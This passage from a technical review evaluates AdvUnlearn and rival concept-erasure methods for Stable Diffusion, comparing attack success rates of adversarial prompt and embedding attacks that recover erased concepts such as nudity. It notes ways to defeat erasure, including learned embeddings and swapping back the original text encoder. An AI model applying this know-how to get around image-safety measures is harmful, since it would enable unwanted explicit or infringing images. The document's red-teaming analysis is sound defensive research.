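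*To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the attack, used 142 nudity prompts from I2P and 50 Van Gogh prompts. The AdvUnlearn results are consistent with prompt sets of the same sizes.

| Erased concept | Prompts | ESD | SalUn | ScissorHands | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 142 | 73.24% | 11.27% | 7.04% | 21.13% |
| Van Gogh's style | 50 | 36% | – | – | 2% |
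| Church | 50 | 60% | 62% | 6% | 6% |
| Parachute | 50 | 58% | 74% | 24% | 14% |
| Tench (a fish) | 50 | 48% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| Garbage truck | 50 | 26% | 42% | 2% | 8% |

With so few prompts, chance matters. If the 142 prompts are a random sample of similar prompts, the standard error of AdvUnlearn's nudity result is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.211\times0.789}{142}}\approx0.034,$$

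or 3.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval (computed with Wilson's method, which also works for small counts) runs from about 15% to 29%. The interval for ESD runs from 65% to 80%, so AdvUnlearn's advantage over ESD is far too large to be a sampling accident.

The results for single objects are less precise. One success in 50 for Van Gogh's style is compatible with a true rate from 0.4% to 10.5%. The gap between tench and parachutes is five images, which chance could easily produce. These intervals also leave out variation between training runs.

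SalUn, which fine-tunes only the U-Net weights most closely tied to the concept, did better than AdvUnlearn on nudity, where 16 attacks succeeded against it and 30 against AdvUnlearn. The 9.9-point difference has a standard error of about 4.3, assuming the two results are independent, so SalUn's lead is probably real. But its images were much worse, with an FID of 33.62 against AdvUnlearn's 19.34, and it wasn't as robust on churches or parachutes. ScissorHands, which also concentrates on selected weights, had low ASRs on almost every concept but damaged image generation even more. After it erased nudity, the model produced similar-looking images whatever the prompt. AdvUnlearn is the only method in the table that combines a fairly low ASR on every concept with usable images.

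Nudity appears to be the hardest concept for AdvUnlearn, but some of the gap between its 21% and the single-digit results may come from differences in the tests. In the nudity test, the attacker had five tokens instead of three. People wrote the I2P nudity prompts for image generators, while GPT-4 wrote the object prompts. The detectors also differed.

### Typed words and learned vectors

Zhang and colleagues also ran three other attacks on all six models. PEZ and PH2P build an entire new prompt from real tokens to match a picture of the concept. CCE learns a new token embedding from several pictures and inserts it into the prompt.

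| Attack | Input it searches over | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute | Tench | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | Whole prompt of real tokens | 3.52% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PH2P | Whole prompt of real tokens | 5.63% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | A few real tokens before the prompt | 21.13% | 2% | 6% | 14% | 4% | 8% |
| CCE | One learned token embedding | 39.44% | 28% | 36% | 48% | 24% | 44% |

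CCE was the strongest attack on every concept. It can use any embedding, not just those of real tokens, so it can find one that makes the U-Net draw a church even if no real word in the same position would.

ASR rises most for the concepts that had looked safest. It rises from 21.13% to 39.44% for nudity, but from 6% to 36% for churches and from 2% to 28% for Van Gogh's style. Parachutes and garbage trucks now have higher ASRs than nudity. The earlier low ASRs for styles and objects therefore show how well the encoder resists real words, but they are weak evidence of how completely it blocks the concept.

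This result is somewhat surprising, because AdvUnlearn's inner attack also searches over continuous vectors. This may be because the inner attack is short and starts from a random prefix, so training never reaches many of the points that an image-guided search can find. The AdvUnlearn paper gives no CCE results for ESD or the other methods, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training helps against this kind of attack.

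P4D, another white-box attack that uses real tokens, had an ASR of 19.72% for nudity, or 28 of the 142 prompts. Zhang and colleagues expected it to do slightly worse than UnlearnDiffAtk because it uses the same loss as the inner attack, but a difference of two prompts is too small to confirm that explanation. Each attack, run separately against the erased model itself, succeeded for about a fifth of the prompts.

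Users who can only type a prompt cannot enter a learned vector, so only someone who has downloaded the model can attack it with CCE.

### Re-tests by other groups

Two papers tested AdvUnlearn while presenting rival methods that also train the text encoder. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used three published sets of adversarial prompts for nudity. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) used the same three sets and added the sexual prompts from I2P, which were not optimised as attacks, and a set made with the SneakyPrompt attack. Each table cell gives the ASR of the original Stable Diffusion v1.4, followed by that of AdvUnlearn.

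| Prompt set | Farashah and colleagues | Yousaf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 93.20% → 2.10% | 80.4% → 0.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 98.13% → 0.93% | 98.1% → 0.0% |
| P4D | 86.40% → 1.10% | 82.4% → 0.0% |
| SneakyPrompt | – | 42.7% → 0.8% |
| I2P, sexual prompts | – | 34.3% → 1.1% |
| Average | 92.58% → 1.38% | 67.6% → 0.4% |

Neither group had a reason to favour AdvUnlearn, and both criticise its effect on harmless prompts. Yousaf and colleagues nevertheless found that it had the lowest average ASR of all the methods they compared, including their own. The Ring-A-Bell set has only 107 prompts and the SneakyPrompt set 124, so 0.93% and 0.8% are one success each.

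The two papers are not fully independent, though. A supplementary table by Yousaf and colleagues, for Stable Diffusion v1.5, contains the same three AdvUnlearn figures that Farashah and colleagues report for v1.4, and the figures for several other methods match too. Separate experiments on different models are very unlikely to agree to two decimal places, so the supplementary table shouldn't count as another confirmation. The 0.4% average comes from a different table with different values and appears to be a separate measurement.

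*SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) reports another measure, the average reduction per prompt in the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet finds in the erased model's images compared with the original model's. AdvUnlearn's average reduction was between 88.8% and 97.2% on four sets of ordinary unsafe prompts, and between 92.5% and 99.7% on three sets of adversarial prompts.

These percentages measure the reduction in exposed body parts, so they can't be converted to ASR. If the original model shows four exposed body parts and the erased model shows one, the reduction is 75%, but an ASR test would still count the image as a successful attack. A 92.5% reduction therefore doesn't mean that 7.5% of the attacks worked.

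The lowest of the seven results, 88.8%, came from a set of non-adversarial prompts, which were plain descriptions of sexual images written by an image-captioning model. These prompts are shorter than those in the other sets, which Hu and colleagues suggest may make them harder to defend against. Among the adversarial sets, the lowest result came from SneakyPrompt. It was the only attack in the study that made new prompts for each erased model, by submitting attempts and checking the resulting images. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion produced their prompts without using the erased model, and AdvUnlearn removed 99.7% and 98.9% of the body parts on those sets.

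White-box re-tests, in which the attack has access to the erased model, are rarer. Farashah and colleagues erased ten celebrities at once and then ran UnlearnDiffAtk. A face-recognition program found an erased celebrity in 3 of 50 images (6%) from AdvUnlearn and in 92% of images from ESD. A white-box version of Ring-A-Bell recovered no erased celebrity in 250 images from AdvUnlearn. The confidence interval for the 6% runs from 2% to 16%, so the result is consistent with the 2024 results for objects.

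The program counts an image without a face as a failed attack, and AdvUnlearn often leaves the face out. On ordinary prompts for erased celebrities, the program found a face in only 70.8% of images after one person was erased and in 82.8% after five were erased. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from images that show nobody recognisable. This is still a success if the aim is only to prevent pictures of a particular person, but it isn't precise erasure.

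### Why 21% and 1% are compatible

The re-tests that gave about 1% used ready-made prompts, while UnlearnDiffAtk makes a new prompt against the erased model. Let D(p) be 1 if the detector finds the concept in the image for prompt p, and 0 otherwise. Let δ₀ be a change to the prompt that an attacker found on some other model, and S the set of changes the attacker may make. Then the two tests measure

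$$\text{ASR}_{\text{ready-made}}=\mathbb{E}_p\big[D(p+\delta_0)\big],\qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{tailored}}=\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}D(p+\delta)\Big].$$

If δ₀ belongs to S, a perfect tailored search can't do worse on the same prompts, because it could return δ₀. It will usually do better, because a ready-made prompt exploits a weakness of the model it was made for, and the erased model may not have that weakness.

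P4D provides the closest thing to a direct comparison between attacking a model and reusing existing prompts. When Zhang et al. ran the attack against AdvUnlearn itself, it succeeded for 19.72% of prompts. Farashah et al. instead reused a published set of P4D prompts, of which 1.10% succeeded. The starting prompts and perhaps the detector settings also differed, but that is unlikely to account for an 18-fold gap. Differences in training are also unlikely to explain it, because Yousaf et al. and Hu et al. both tested publicly released versions of the erased models and still got low figures.

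Ready-made prompts may also be especially weak against a changed text encoder. Hu and colleagues describe Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion as using a substitute text encoder to search for text whose embedding is close to that of an unsafe prompt. AdvUnlearn retrains the encoder, so the same text produces a different embedding. Even if the retrained encoder still embedded the adversarial text close to the word "nudity", the attacker would gain little, because training has made that word harmless.

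The same reasoning may explain why one white-box attack did poorly. Yousaf and colleagues ran U3-Attack, which looks for paraphrases whose CLIP text embeddings match that of an unsafe phrase, on 310 prompts with two images each. Depending on the detector, ASR was between 2.6% and 6.8% for AdvUnlearn and between 84.5% and 95.5% for the original model. An attacker who matches text embeddings isn't directly searching for a vector from which the U-Net will draw the concept. UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D, which use the erased model's noise predictions to guide their search, found many more failures.

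The choice of detector alone can also change an ASR by a large factor, as with the 2.6% and 6.8% for U3-Attack, which come from the same images. NudeNet can flag far more images from newer models than other detectors do. Farashah and colleagues ran the MMA-Diffusion prompts on FLUX.1-dev, a more recent generator, without any erasure. The ASR on the resulting images was 67.90% with NudeNet and 11.50% with LlavaGuard, a model trained to rate the safety of images. When they inspected some of the images that NudeNet had flagged after erasure, they found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. The difference between 0.3% and 2.10% on MMA-Diffusion could have a similar cause, since they lowered NudeNet's confidence threshold for that set from 0.6 to 0.45.

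Results of around 1% also depend on how often the tester tries each prompt, because the same prompt can give a safe picture from one sample of starting noise and an unsafe one from another. Yousaf and colleagues used one fixed random seed for all their evaluation runs. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) describes a stricter test for nudity, which reruns the prompts that looked safe with one seed using 20 others. It concludes that a reliable test has to vary the starting noise as well as the prompt.

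If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing nudity on each independent attempt, a user who runs it 20 times has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, chance of getting at least one such image. The real figure could be much lower if the failures come from a few bad prompts and the rest are safe with every seed. The published AdvUnlearn results don't show whether the failures are concentrated in this way.

The success rate therefore depends on the attacker. About 1% is a reasonable estimate for someone who copies a known adversarial prompt and tries it once. Someone who can run a search against the erased model should expect to succeed on about a fifth of nudity prompts by searching over real tokens, and on about two fifths by learning an embedding. These rates are for attacks that researchers have tried, and a better search could raise them.

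In all of these tests, the attacker also leaves the model unchanged. Farashah and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who change the weights, for instance by fine-tuning the model on a few images of the erased concept. Someone who has downloaded an AdvUnlearn model doesn't need fine-tuning to recover the concept. AdvUnlearn doesn't change the U-Net, and the original CLIP encoder is public, so they can put the original encoder back.

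## Text encoder against U-Net: the direct comparison

AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder rather than the U-Net because Zhang and colleagues got much better results from the text encoder when they trained each network with the same loss. That advantage looks solid for the ESD loss on Stable Diffusion v1.4, but it doesn't extend to adversarial erasure in general. AEGIS, a 2026 method with a different erasure target, reaches similar or lower attack success rates by training the U-Net.

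### Five runs out of eight

AdvUnlearn adds an inner attack and a retain term to ESD. Each can be included or left out, and either the text encoder or the U-Net can be trained, which gives eight combinations. Zhang and colleagues report five of them for erasing nudity, all tested with UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Trained network | Inner attack | Retain set | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 100% | 16.70 |
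| U-Net (ESD) | No | No | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| U-Net | Yes | No | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| U-Net | No | Yes | not reported | not reported |
| U-Net (AdvUnlearn) | Yes | Yes | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| Encoder (ESD) | No | No | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| Encoder | Yes | No | not reported | not reported |
| Encoder | No | Yes | not reported | not reported |
| Encoder (AdvUnlearn) | Yes | Yes | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Applying plain ESD to the text encoder instead of the U-Net stops nearly all attacks, even without adversarial training. Of 142 prompts, 104 succeed against the U-Net version and 5 against the encoder version. But the encoder version also severely degrades image quality, raising FID 42.4 points above the original model's, compared with 1.5 points for the U-Net version.

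The 3.52% ASR is therefore weak evidence of robust erasure. A nudity detector finds no nudity in unrecognisable pictures, so a low ASR can mean either that the concept was erased or that the model can no longer generate usable images. EraseDiff, another method in the same paper, has an even lower ASR of 2.11%, but its FID is 233.31 and it produces much the same picture for every prompt.

The full method reverses about 94% of that damage to FID, but the number of successful attacks rises from 5 to 30. On the U-Net, 92 attacks still succeed against the full method, only 12 fewer than against plain ESD. That difference of 8.5 percentage points could be chance, since its standard error is about 5.5 if we treat the two results as independent. The text encoder and U-Net versions of AdvUnlearn differ by 62 prompts, or about eight standard errors.

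The retain weight γ is unlikely to explain the gap between the encoder and the U-Net. Zhang and colleagues chose it by a search between 0 and 1 and show its effect only for the encoder, so it may suit the encoder better. But even with no retain term, the U-Net does worse than the encoder on both measures, and a larger weight tends to raise ASR, so changing the weight probably wouldn't bring the U-Net near 21%. The learning rate or the length of training could still matter, and the paper doesn't vary them for the U-Net.

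The 43.48% for adversarial training without the retain set needs some caution because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 142 prompts. 61 successes would give 42.96% and 62 would give 43.66%, while 60 out of 138 would fit. The paper's text also describes the drop from 73.24% as roughly 20%, when it is about 30 points. This run may have used a slightly different set of prompts, or the table may contain a mistake. Only a large error would change the ranking, though.

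There is less evidence on image quality. Zhang and colleagues give no CLIP score for the U-Net version, so their finding that the encoder version loses no more quality than the U-Net version rests on an FID difference of half a point. Li and colleagues later listed a CLIP score of 0.290 and an FID of 19.34 for AdvUnlearn on the U-Net. Both numbers are identical to the encoder's in the 2024 paper, so they appear to have been copied from the wrong version.

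### What the inner attack adds on the encoder

The most important missing experiment is to train the text encoder with the retain set but without the inner attack. If the resulting ASR were 60%, the search for adversarial prompts would account for 39 points of AdvUnlearn's robustness. If it were 25%, the search would add almost nothing, and the method's success would come from the choice of network and the retain set.

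The experiments in the paper's appendix don't settle this, because they all use the attack during training. They vary the weight of the retain term, the retain prompts and how the perturbation enters the prompt. Two later papers re-tested AdvUnlearn, but neither trained the text encoder without the attack. Li and colleagues applied AdvUnlearn to the U-Net, and Yousaf and colleagues tested a publicly released model.

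The nearest substitute is the fast variant, which uses one attack step instead of 30. With this variant, 41 prompts succeeded, compared with 30 for the full method. That difference is about one and a half standard errors, so the other 29 steps may add little.

The fast variant still takes one attack step, so it is not equivalent to training without an attack. It starts from a random prefix and moves every number in it by a fixed amount in the direction that helps the attacker. Even without that step, the encoder would be trained on the concept's name behind a new random prefix at each update, and it might learn more from this than from the bare name. A proper control would therefore need two versions, one with the bare name and one with an unoptimised random prefix.

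Zhang and colleagues also tried inserting the perturbation by replacing the concept's name with the learned vector, or by adding the vector to the name's embedding. Both methods still involved a search for adversarial prompts, but their ASRs were clearly higher than the default's. So an inner attack doesn't guarantee a low ASR on the encoder, and the default may work partly because it keeps the concept's name intact in the training prompt.

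The 30-point drop the attack produced on the U-Net may not carry over to the encoder. Plain ESD on the encoder already has a very low ASR, so the attack has almost nothing to remove there until the retain term brings some of the concept back. The attack would then serve to limit that return, but none of the five runs measures how well it does so.

There is some evidence that an encoder can resist ready-made adversarial prompts without adversarial training. DES, which trains the encoder with a different loss and no inner attack, had an average ASR of 1.0% in tests by Yousaf and colleagues, against 0.4% for AdvUnlearn. But those tests mostly reused existing prompts, so they don't show how well DES would resist an attack such as UnlearnDiffAtk.

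### RACE: adversarial training on the U-Net

If the text encoder were generally the better place to train, adversarial methods that don't train it should do worse. Of these methods, RACE (2024) is the most similar to AdvUnlearn. Its inner attack changes each number in the encoder's output by at most 0.1, and RACE then updates the U-Net to erase the concept for the changed vectors.

Kim and colleagues compared RACE with ESD on seven concepts, using UnlearnDiffAtk for the attack.

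| Erased concept | ASR, ESD → RACE | FID, ESD → RACE |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 80% → 47% | 18.88 → 25.16 |
| Violence | 79% → 68% | 21.55 → 28.71 |
| Illegal acts | 85% → 80% | 21.50 → 24.87 |
| Van Gogh's style | 36% → 4% | 19.16 → 20.65 |
| Church | 68% → 38% | 19.68 → 23.92 |
| Parachute | 60% → 38% | 19.72 → 26.42 |
| Golf ball | 16% → 6% | 20.64 → 25.38 |

As with nudity, the training partly protects against most of the other concepts and damages the images, but it gives almost no protection against broad concepts such as violence and illegal acts.

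Preserving image quality also reduces robustness here. When Kim and colleagues added a penalty on changes to the weights, FID for nudity improved only from 25.16 to 24.42, while ASR rose from 47% to 62%. That increase undid almost half of the robustness gain over ESD.

Van Gogh's style is the exception. Attacks succeed 4% of the time against RACE, close to the 2% against AdvUnlearn's encoder, and RACE's FID rises by only 1.5 points. Kim and colleagues suggest that erasing a style does less damage because ESD then mainly changes the cross-attention layers. If so, the choice of layers within the U-Net also matters, and a single verdict on the whole U-Net would be too broad.

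RACE doesn't appear in the result tables of Li and colleagues or Yousaf and colleagues, so its figures can only be compared with AdvUnlearn's across papers. Small differences in such a comparison mean little, since even for the same method, ESD on nudity, Kim and colleagues measured 80% and Zhang and colleagues 73.24%.

### STEREO and AEGIS: other ways to train the U-Net

STEREO (2025) and AEGIS (2026) also use adversarial prompts in training and update the U-Net. Yousaf and colleagues classify STEREO as a U-Net method, and Li and colleagues state that every method in their comparison, including their own AEGIS, works on the U-Net.

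That comparison includes AdvUnlearn on the U-Net for all six concepts in the 2024 paper, with the same attack settings. The next table adds Zhang and colleagues' results for the text encoder. Each cell gives ASR, then FID. The FID for nudity with AdvUnlearn on the U-Net comes from the 2024 paper.

| Erased concept | AdvUnlearn, encoder | AdvUnlearn, U-Net | STEREO, U-Net | AEGIS, U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
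| Nudity | 21.13% / 19.34 | 64.79% / 19.88 | 14.08% / 18.27 | 8.45% / 17.43 |
| Van Gogh's style | 2% / 16.96 | 38% / 19.42 | 30% / 20.42 | 12% / 17.25 |
| Church | 6% / 18.06 | 58% / 20.32 | 28% / 20.57 | 6% / 19.06 |
| Parachute | 14% / 17.78 | 52% / 20.31 | – | 16% / 17.78 |
| Tench | 4% / 17.26 | 40% / 18.05 | – | 6% / 17.26 |
| Garbage truck | 8% / 17.92 | 24% / 24.45 | – | 8% / 19.84 |

With AdvUnlearn's loss, training the text encoder works better than training the U-Net for every concept and on both measures. The 2024 paper compared the two networks only for nudity, so these results add useful support for its claim. When applied to the U-Net, AdvUnlearn is hardly better than plain ESD for any of these concepts, and slightly worse for Van Gogh's style (38% against 36%).

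For nudity, 12 of 142 attacks succeed against AEGIS, compared with 30 against AdvUnlearn's encoder. The difference is about three standard errors, and AEGIS also has the better FID and CLIP score. On the four objects, the two methods differ by at most one image. AdvUnlearn's encoder still does better on Van Gogh's style, but only by five images out of 50.

P4D gives a similar result for nudity. AdvUnlearn's encoder had an ASR of 19.72% in the 2024 paper. In a later test, AEGIS had an ASR of 12.06%, and AdvUnlearn on the U-Net had 80.14%. The later test seems to have been harder, because ESD's ASR was 87.94% there and 71.27% in the 2024 paper.

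STEREO's results are mixed. Its attack success rate for nudity is 14.08%, lower than the encoder's 21.13%, but the difference is only ten prompts and may be chance. P4D succeeded against STEREO in 45.77% of cases. On Van Gogh's style and churches, STEREO does much worse than the encoder.

Some cells in the AEGIS tables look unreliable. Its FIDs for parachutes and tench are identical, to two decimals, to those of AdvUnlearn's encoder in the 2024 paper. In the table for Van Gogh's style, three consecutive methods have ASRs of 72%, 52% and 36%, the same as three others. AEGIS also gives two figures for ESD on nudity, 73.24% and 76.05%. These problems are not enough to account for the nudity result, but they are a reason not to rely on any single small difference.

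### The erasure target matters as much as the network

Li and colleagues trace the weakness of ESD to its use of a single word. After they erased "nudity", the model's noise predictions had moved well away from the original's for "nudity" and "naked", but much less for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". Even without an attack, a U-Net trained with AdvUnlearn still produced nudity for 15.45% of the test prompts.

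This is why AEGIS uses a learned embedding c′ in the ESD target instead of the concept's name c. At each update, it adjusts c′ to lower

$$\left\|\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c',t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\right\|_2^2+\left\|\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c',t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c,t)\right\|_2^2 .$$

The original model's response to c′ should match both its own response to the concept's name and the copy's current response to that name. This is meant to place c′ near the centre of the group of related words. ESD's formula then steers the copy away from c′ instead of from the single word "nudity".

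In an ablation, AEGIS has an ASR of 52.11% for nudity without this target. With the new target and a COCO retain set in place of the weight penalty, ASR is 9.93% and FID is 18.15. That version still trains the U-Net with an inner attack and retain prompts, so it is close to the U-Net version of AdvUnlearn, which scored 64.79%. The main difference is the target, although AEGIS also adjusts the gradients when erasure and retention conflict. Its ASR is about 55 points lower than that of the U-Net version of AdvUnlearn, while moving AdvUnlearn to the text encoder lowered ASR by about 44 points.

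The U-Net's poor result in the 2024 comparison therefore seems to come from combining it with ESD's usual target. Neither paper trains the encoder with the learned target, so we don't know whether the encoder would regain its lead. The encoder might improve very little, because its ASR is already low, or it might improve as much as the U-Net did.

### A common test of STEREO and AdvUnlearn's encoder

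Yousaf and colleagues tested STEREO and the encoder version of AdvUnlearn under identical conditions, which avoids comparing results across papers. On mostly ready-made prompts, the average ASR was 2.5% for STEREO and 0.4% for AdvUnlearn. The gap is small in number of prompts. On the SneakyPrompt set, four prompts succeeded against STEREO and one against AdvUnlearn, while on Ring-A-Bell the counts were three and zero.

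Neither method is consistently better on harmless prompts. STEREO scored 69.9 on TIFA, which checks whether the details of a prompt appear in the image, and AdvUnlearn scored 63.1. On GenEval, a similar test limited to objects, counts and colours, AdvUnlearn scored higher, with 54.2 against 46.7. AdvUnlearn also has a slightly better FID, 20.67 against 21.69. The two methods differ in their losses as well as in the network they train, so this comparison can't show which network is better.

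### Other models

All of these comparisons use Stable Diffusion v1.4, and results on this model don't always carry over to others. Li and colleagues repeated their tests on Stable Diffusion v2.1, which has a different text encoder (OpenCLIP) and different training data. The ASR of AEGIS rose from 8.45% to 26.76% for nudity, from 12% to 28% for Van Gogh's style and from 6% to 16% for churches, but the ASR of AdvUnlearn on the U-Net fell from 64.79% to 58.45% for nudity.

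Training the encoder doesn't avoid this problem. SAGE, the encoder method of Yousaf and colleagues, had an average ASR of 1.2% on v1.4 and 12.2% on v2.1. Neither group trained v2.1's encoder with AdvUnlearn, so the encoder's advantage over the U-Net is untested on that version.

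## Why the text encoder might be the better place

With AdvUnlearn's loss, training the text encoder clearly works better than training the U-Net, but that result alone doesn't show why. Zhang and colleagues tried the encoder because it has fewer parameters, so it should train faster, and because a trained encoder might also work in other diffusion models. They also cited evidence that visual concepts are concentrated in one small part of the encoder but spread over many layers of the U-Net.

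More recent work also argues that self-attention spreads a concept over the whole prompt, and that a prompt can influence the image only through the encoder's output. The last argument is the strongest, but it shows only that changing the encoder can be enough to stop a prompt, not that changing the U-Net must work worse.

### Tracing a concept through the model

The evidence Zhang and colleagues cited comes from Basu and colleagues, who used causal tracing on Stable Diffusion v1. This method compares three runs of the model on the same prompt, such as one for a house in the style of Van Gogh.

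1. In the clean run, the model generates the image as usual.
2. In the corrupted run, random noise on the token embeddings of "Van Gogh" makes the image lose the style.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but one layer receives its activations (the numbers it computed) from the clean run. If the style returns, that layer counts as a causal state.

CLIP score measures how far the image returns to the caption c. For a layer a, the effect of restoring it is

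$$\text{effect}(a)=\left|\text{CLIP}(x_{\text{restored}(a)},c)-\text{CLIP}(x_{\text{corrupted}},c)\right| .$$

In a made-up example, a corrupted image scores 0.20 and restoring one layer raises the score to 0.29. The effect is 0.09, so the layer probably matters. A layer that raises the score only to 0.21 probably doesn't. To set the cut-off, Basu and colleagues asked people whether restored images matched their captions, using ten prompts for each kind of attribute. They then traced objects, styles, colours and actions, with 168 captions for objects and 560 each for styles and colours.

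In the text encoder, only one of the 24 layers qualified: the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject, such as "Gogh" in "Van Gogh". This position is plausible because each token in CLIP attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of a name is the first that can draw on the whole name. In the U-Net, many of the 70 layers qualified, and they differed between attributes. Its first self-attention layer could restore a style but not an object, a colour or an action.

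Basu and colleagues then tested whether the location matters for editing. Their method, Diff-QuickFix, changes a single matrix W, the output matrix of one self-attention layer in the encoder, by solving

$$\min_W\ \sum_i\left\|Wk_i-v_i\right\|_2^2+\lambda\left\|W-W_0\right\|_2^2 .$$

Here k_i is the input to the matrix at the last token of "Van Gogh", v_i is the original matrix's output for a replacement such as "painting", and W₀ is the original matrix. The first term maps the artist's name to the replacement, and the second keeps the change to W₀ small. The problem has an exact solution that takes less than a second to compute. The edit removed concepts when applied to the first self-attention layer but had no useful effect in any of the other 11.

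This is good evidence that a small change in the encoder can redirect a name. But an erased model also has to withstand prompts that avoid the name. After the edit for Van Gogh, most paraphrases and misspellings no longer produced the style, but "Starry Night painting" still did. Replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Taj Mahal" didn't remove the tower from images of Parisian scenery.

### Tracing fails on later models

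The finding also depends on the model. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on newer generators in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They again found a single causal state in the encoder of Stable Diffusion v2.1, but none in SDXL, which combines two CLIP-type encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses the language model T5. They concluded that a single state appears only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself.

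Only about 5% of SDXL's U-Net layers were causal states, and DeepFloyd's U-Net had no strong ones. So the pattern of causal states being concentrated in the text encoder but spread across the U-Net also doesn't hold across models.

The same paper introduced another way to look for a concept in the U-Net, which changes the prompt instead of restoring activations. A few neighbouring cross-attention layers receive a prompt without the concept, while the other layers receive the original prompt. If the concept disappears from the image, those few layers control it. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, two neighbouring layers out of 16 were enough. In SDXL, it took three layers out of 70 for styles and five for objects. Five people checked 132 pairs of images across the models and saw the expected change in 92.58% of cases. DeepFloyd was again different because the controlling layers changed with the prompt,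 starting at layer 6 for the British monarch and at layer 12 for the president of the United States.

These results don't contradict the 2023 tracing, because restoring a layer tests whether its activations are enough to bring a concept back, while swapping the prompt tests where the text has its effect. Text enters the U-Net through cross-attention, so a concept may depend on a few cross-attention layers even if the ability to draw it is located elsewhere.

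For erasure, though, the 2024 results weaken the case against the U-Net. Basu and colleagues edited only the controlling layers and removed styles and objects from every model they tried except DeepFloyd. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, they could remove a painter's style by switching off 50 to 100 of the 1,280 neurons in each controlling layer, with some loss of image quality. They judged these edits mainly by CLIP score and example images, so the results don't show that such a narrow change would withstand adversarial prompts.

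### How many encoder layers need training

If the first encoder layer held the whole concept, training that layer alone should be enough. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training only the first N layers with AdvUnlearn. Training just the first layer gave satisfactory robustness for styles and objects, but not for nudity. For nudity, robustness improved as they trained more layers, though images matched their prompts slightly less well. They point out that the tracing experiments had used ordinary prompts rather than adversarial ones.

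A later method complicates this result. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, also train only the first block of the encoder. Their method, HiRM, measures the loss at the output of the last block. Write h_t for the vector there at token position t, and r_t for a target vector. The loss for a prompt that contains the concept is

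$$L_{\text{HiRM}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|h_t-r_t\right\|_2^2 .$$

The targets are random directions in one version, HiRM-R, and vectors with a safer meaning in the other, HiRM-S. For nudity, Lee and colleagues make the safer vectors by starting with those of a nude prompt and subtracting the difference between the vectors of similar prompts with and without nudity. The gradient passes back through all the frozen blocks, but only the first block's weights change.

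Lee and colleagues separated the two locations because a loss in the first block damaged the model. On 931 I2P prompts, the original model produced nudity in 24.81% of images, and steering the first block's own output towards random vectors cut this to 0.75%. But on harmless prompts, the CLIP score fell from 0.310 to 0.187, so the images barely matched their text. They explain that early layers hold partial features shared by many concepts, which later layers combine into a full meaning. A loss in the first block can therefore distort much more than the target concept.

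Applying the loss at the last block gave a much better result. The table shows the results against UnlearnDiffAtk for nudity, along with CLIP score on harmless prompts.

| Model | Part of the encoder changed | ASR | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | None | 78.17% | 0.315 |
| Diff-QuickFix | One matrix in the first block | 53.52% | 0.289 |
| HiRM-R | The first block | 22.54% | 0.304 |
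| HiRM-S | The first block | 19.01% | 0.306 |

Attacks succeeded on 32 of the test's 142 prompts against HiRM-R and 27 against HiRM-S, compared with 30 against AdvUnlearn in the 2024 test. The tests weren't identical, since the original model's ASR was 100% in the AdvUnlearn paper and 78.17% here. But ordinary ESD had almost the same ASR in both, 73.24% and 74.65%, so the results for erased models may be roughly comparable.

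So one block can apparently be enough for nudity if the loss acts on the encoder's final output. AdvUnlearn's loss acts even later, on the U-Net's noise prediction, so a late loss can't be the whole explanation. The number of layers that need training seems to depend on the whole method, including the type of target and the retain term, not just on where the encoder holds the concept.

Neither experiment shows that the first block is special. Zhang and colleagues always included it among the layers they trained, and Lee and colleagues varied the position of the loss but always updated the first block. Training only the sixth or the last block with the same loss would be a more direct test.

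The result for Diff-QuickFix also shows that editing the encoder doesn't guarantee robustness. Basu and colleagues had already written in 2023 that an optimised prompt might still produce the concept, because their edit leaves it in the U-Net.

### A concept spreads through the prompt

Diff-QuickFix also changes the mapping for only one token, but self-attention spreads a concept over several. In the prompt "a nude woman in a forest", "woman" and "forest" come after "nude", so the weighted averages that an attention layer computes for them can include information from "nude". The text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1 repeats this mixing over 12 layers, which gives "forest" a different vector from the one it would have in "a woman in a forest".

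Each token in CLIP's text encoder attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first "a" in the prompt can't carry any information about "nude". T5's tokens attend in both directions, so every position can carry that information. This is also why Basu and colleagues could not edit DeepFloyd, which uses T5, by changing the mapping of the subject's last token. The tokens after it also carried essential information about the subject.

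Farashah and colleagues measured how much this spreading matters. Their method, TEA, trains the encoder so that a second network can't distinguish the vectors of a concept prompt from those of a safe prompt about a similar scene. It normally does this at every position that contains a prompt token. For comparison, they marked by hand the words that name the concept and retrained the encoder, applying the alignment loss only to those words. The table also includes a run from another of their experiments, which aligned all tokens but doubled the weight of the term that preserves safe prompts.

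| Tokens aligned | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 93.20% | 98.13% | 86.40% | – | 31.51 |
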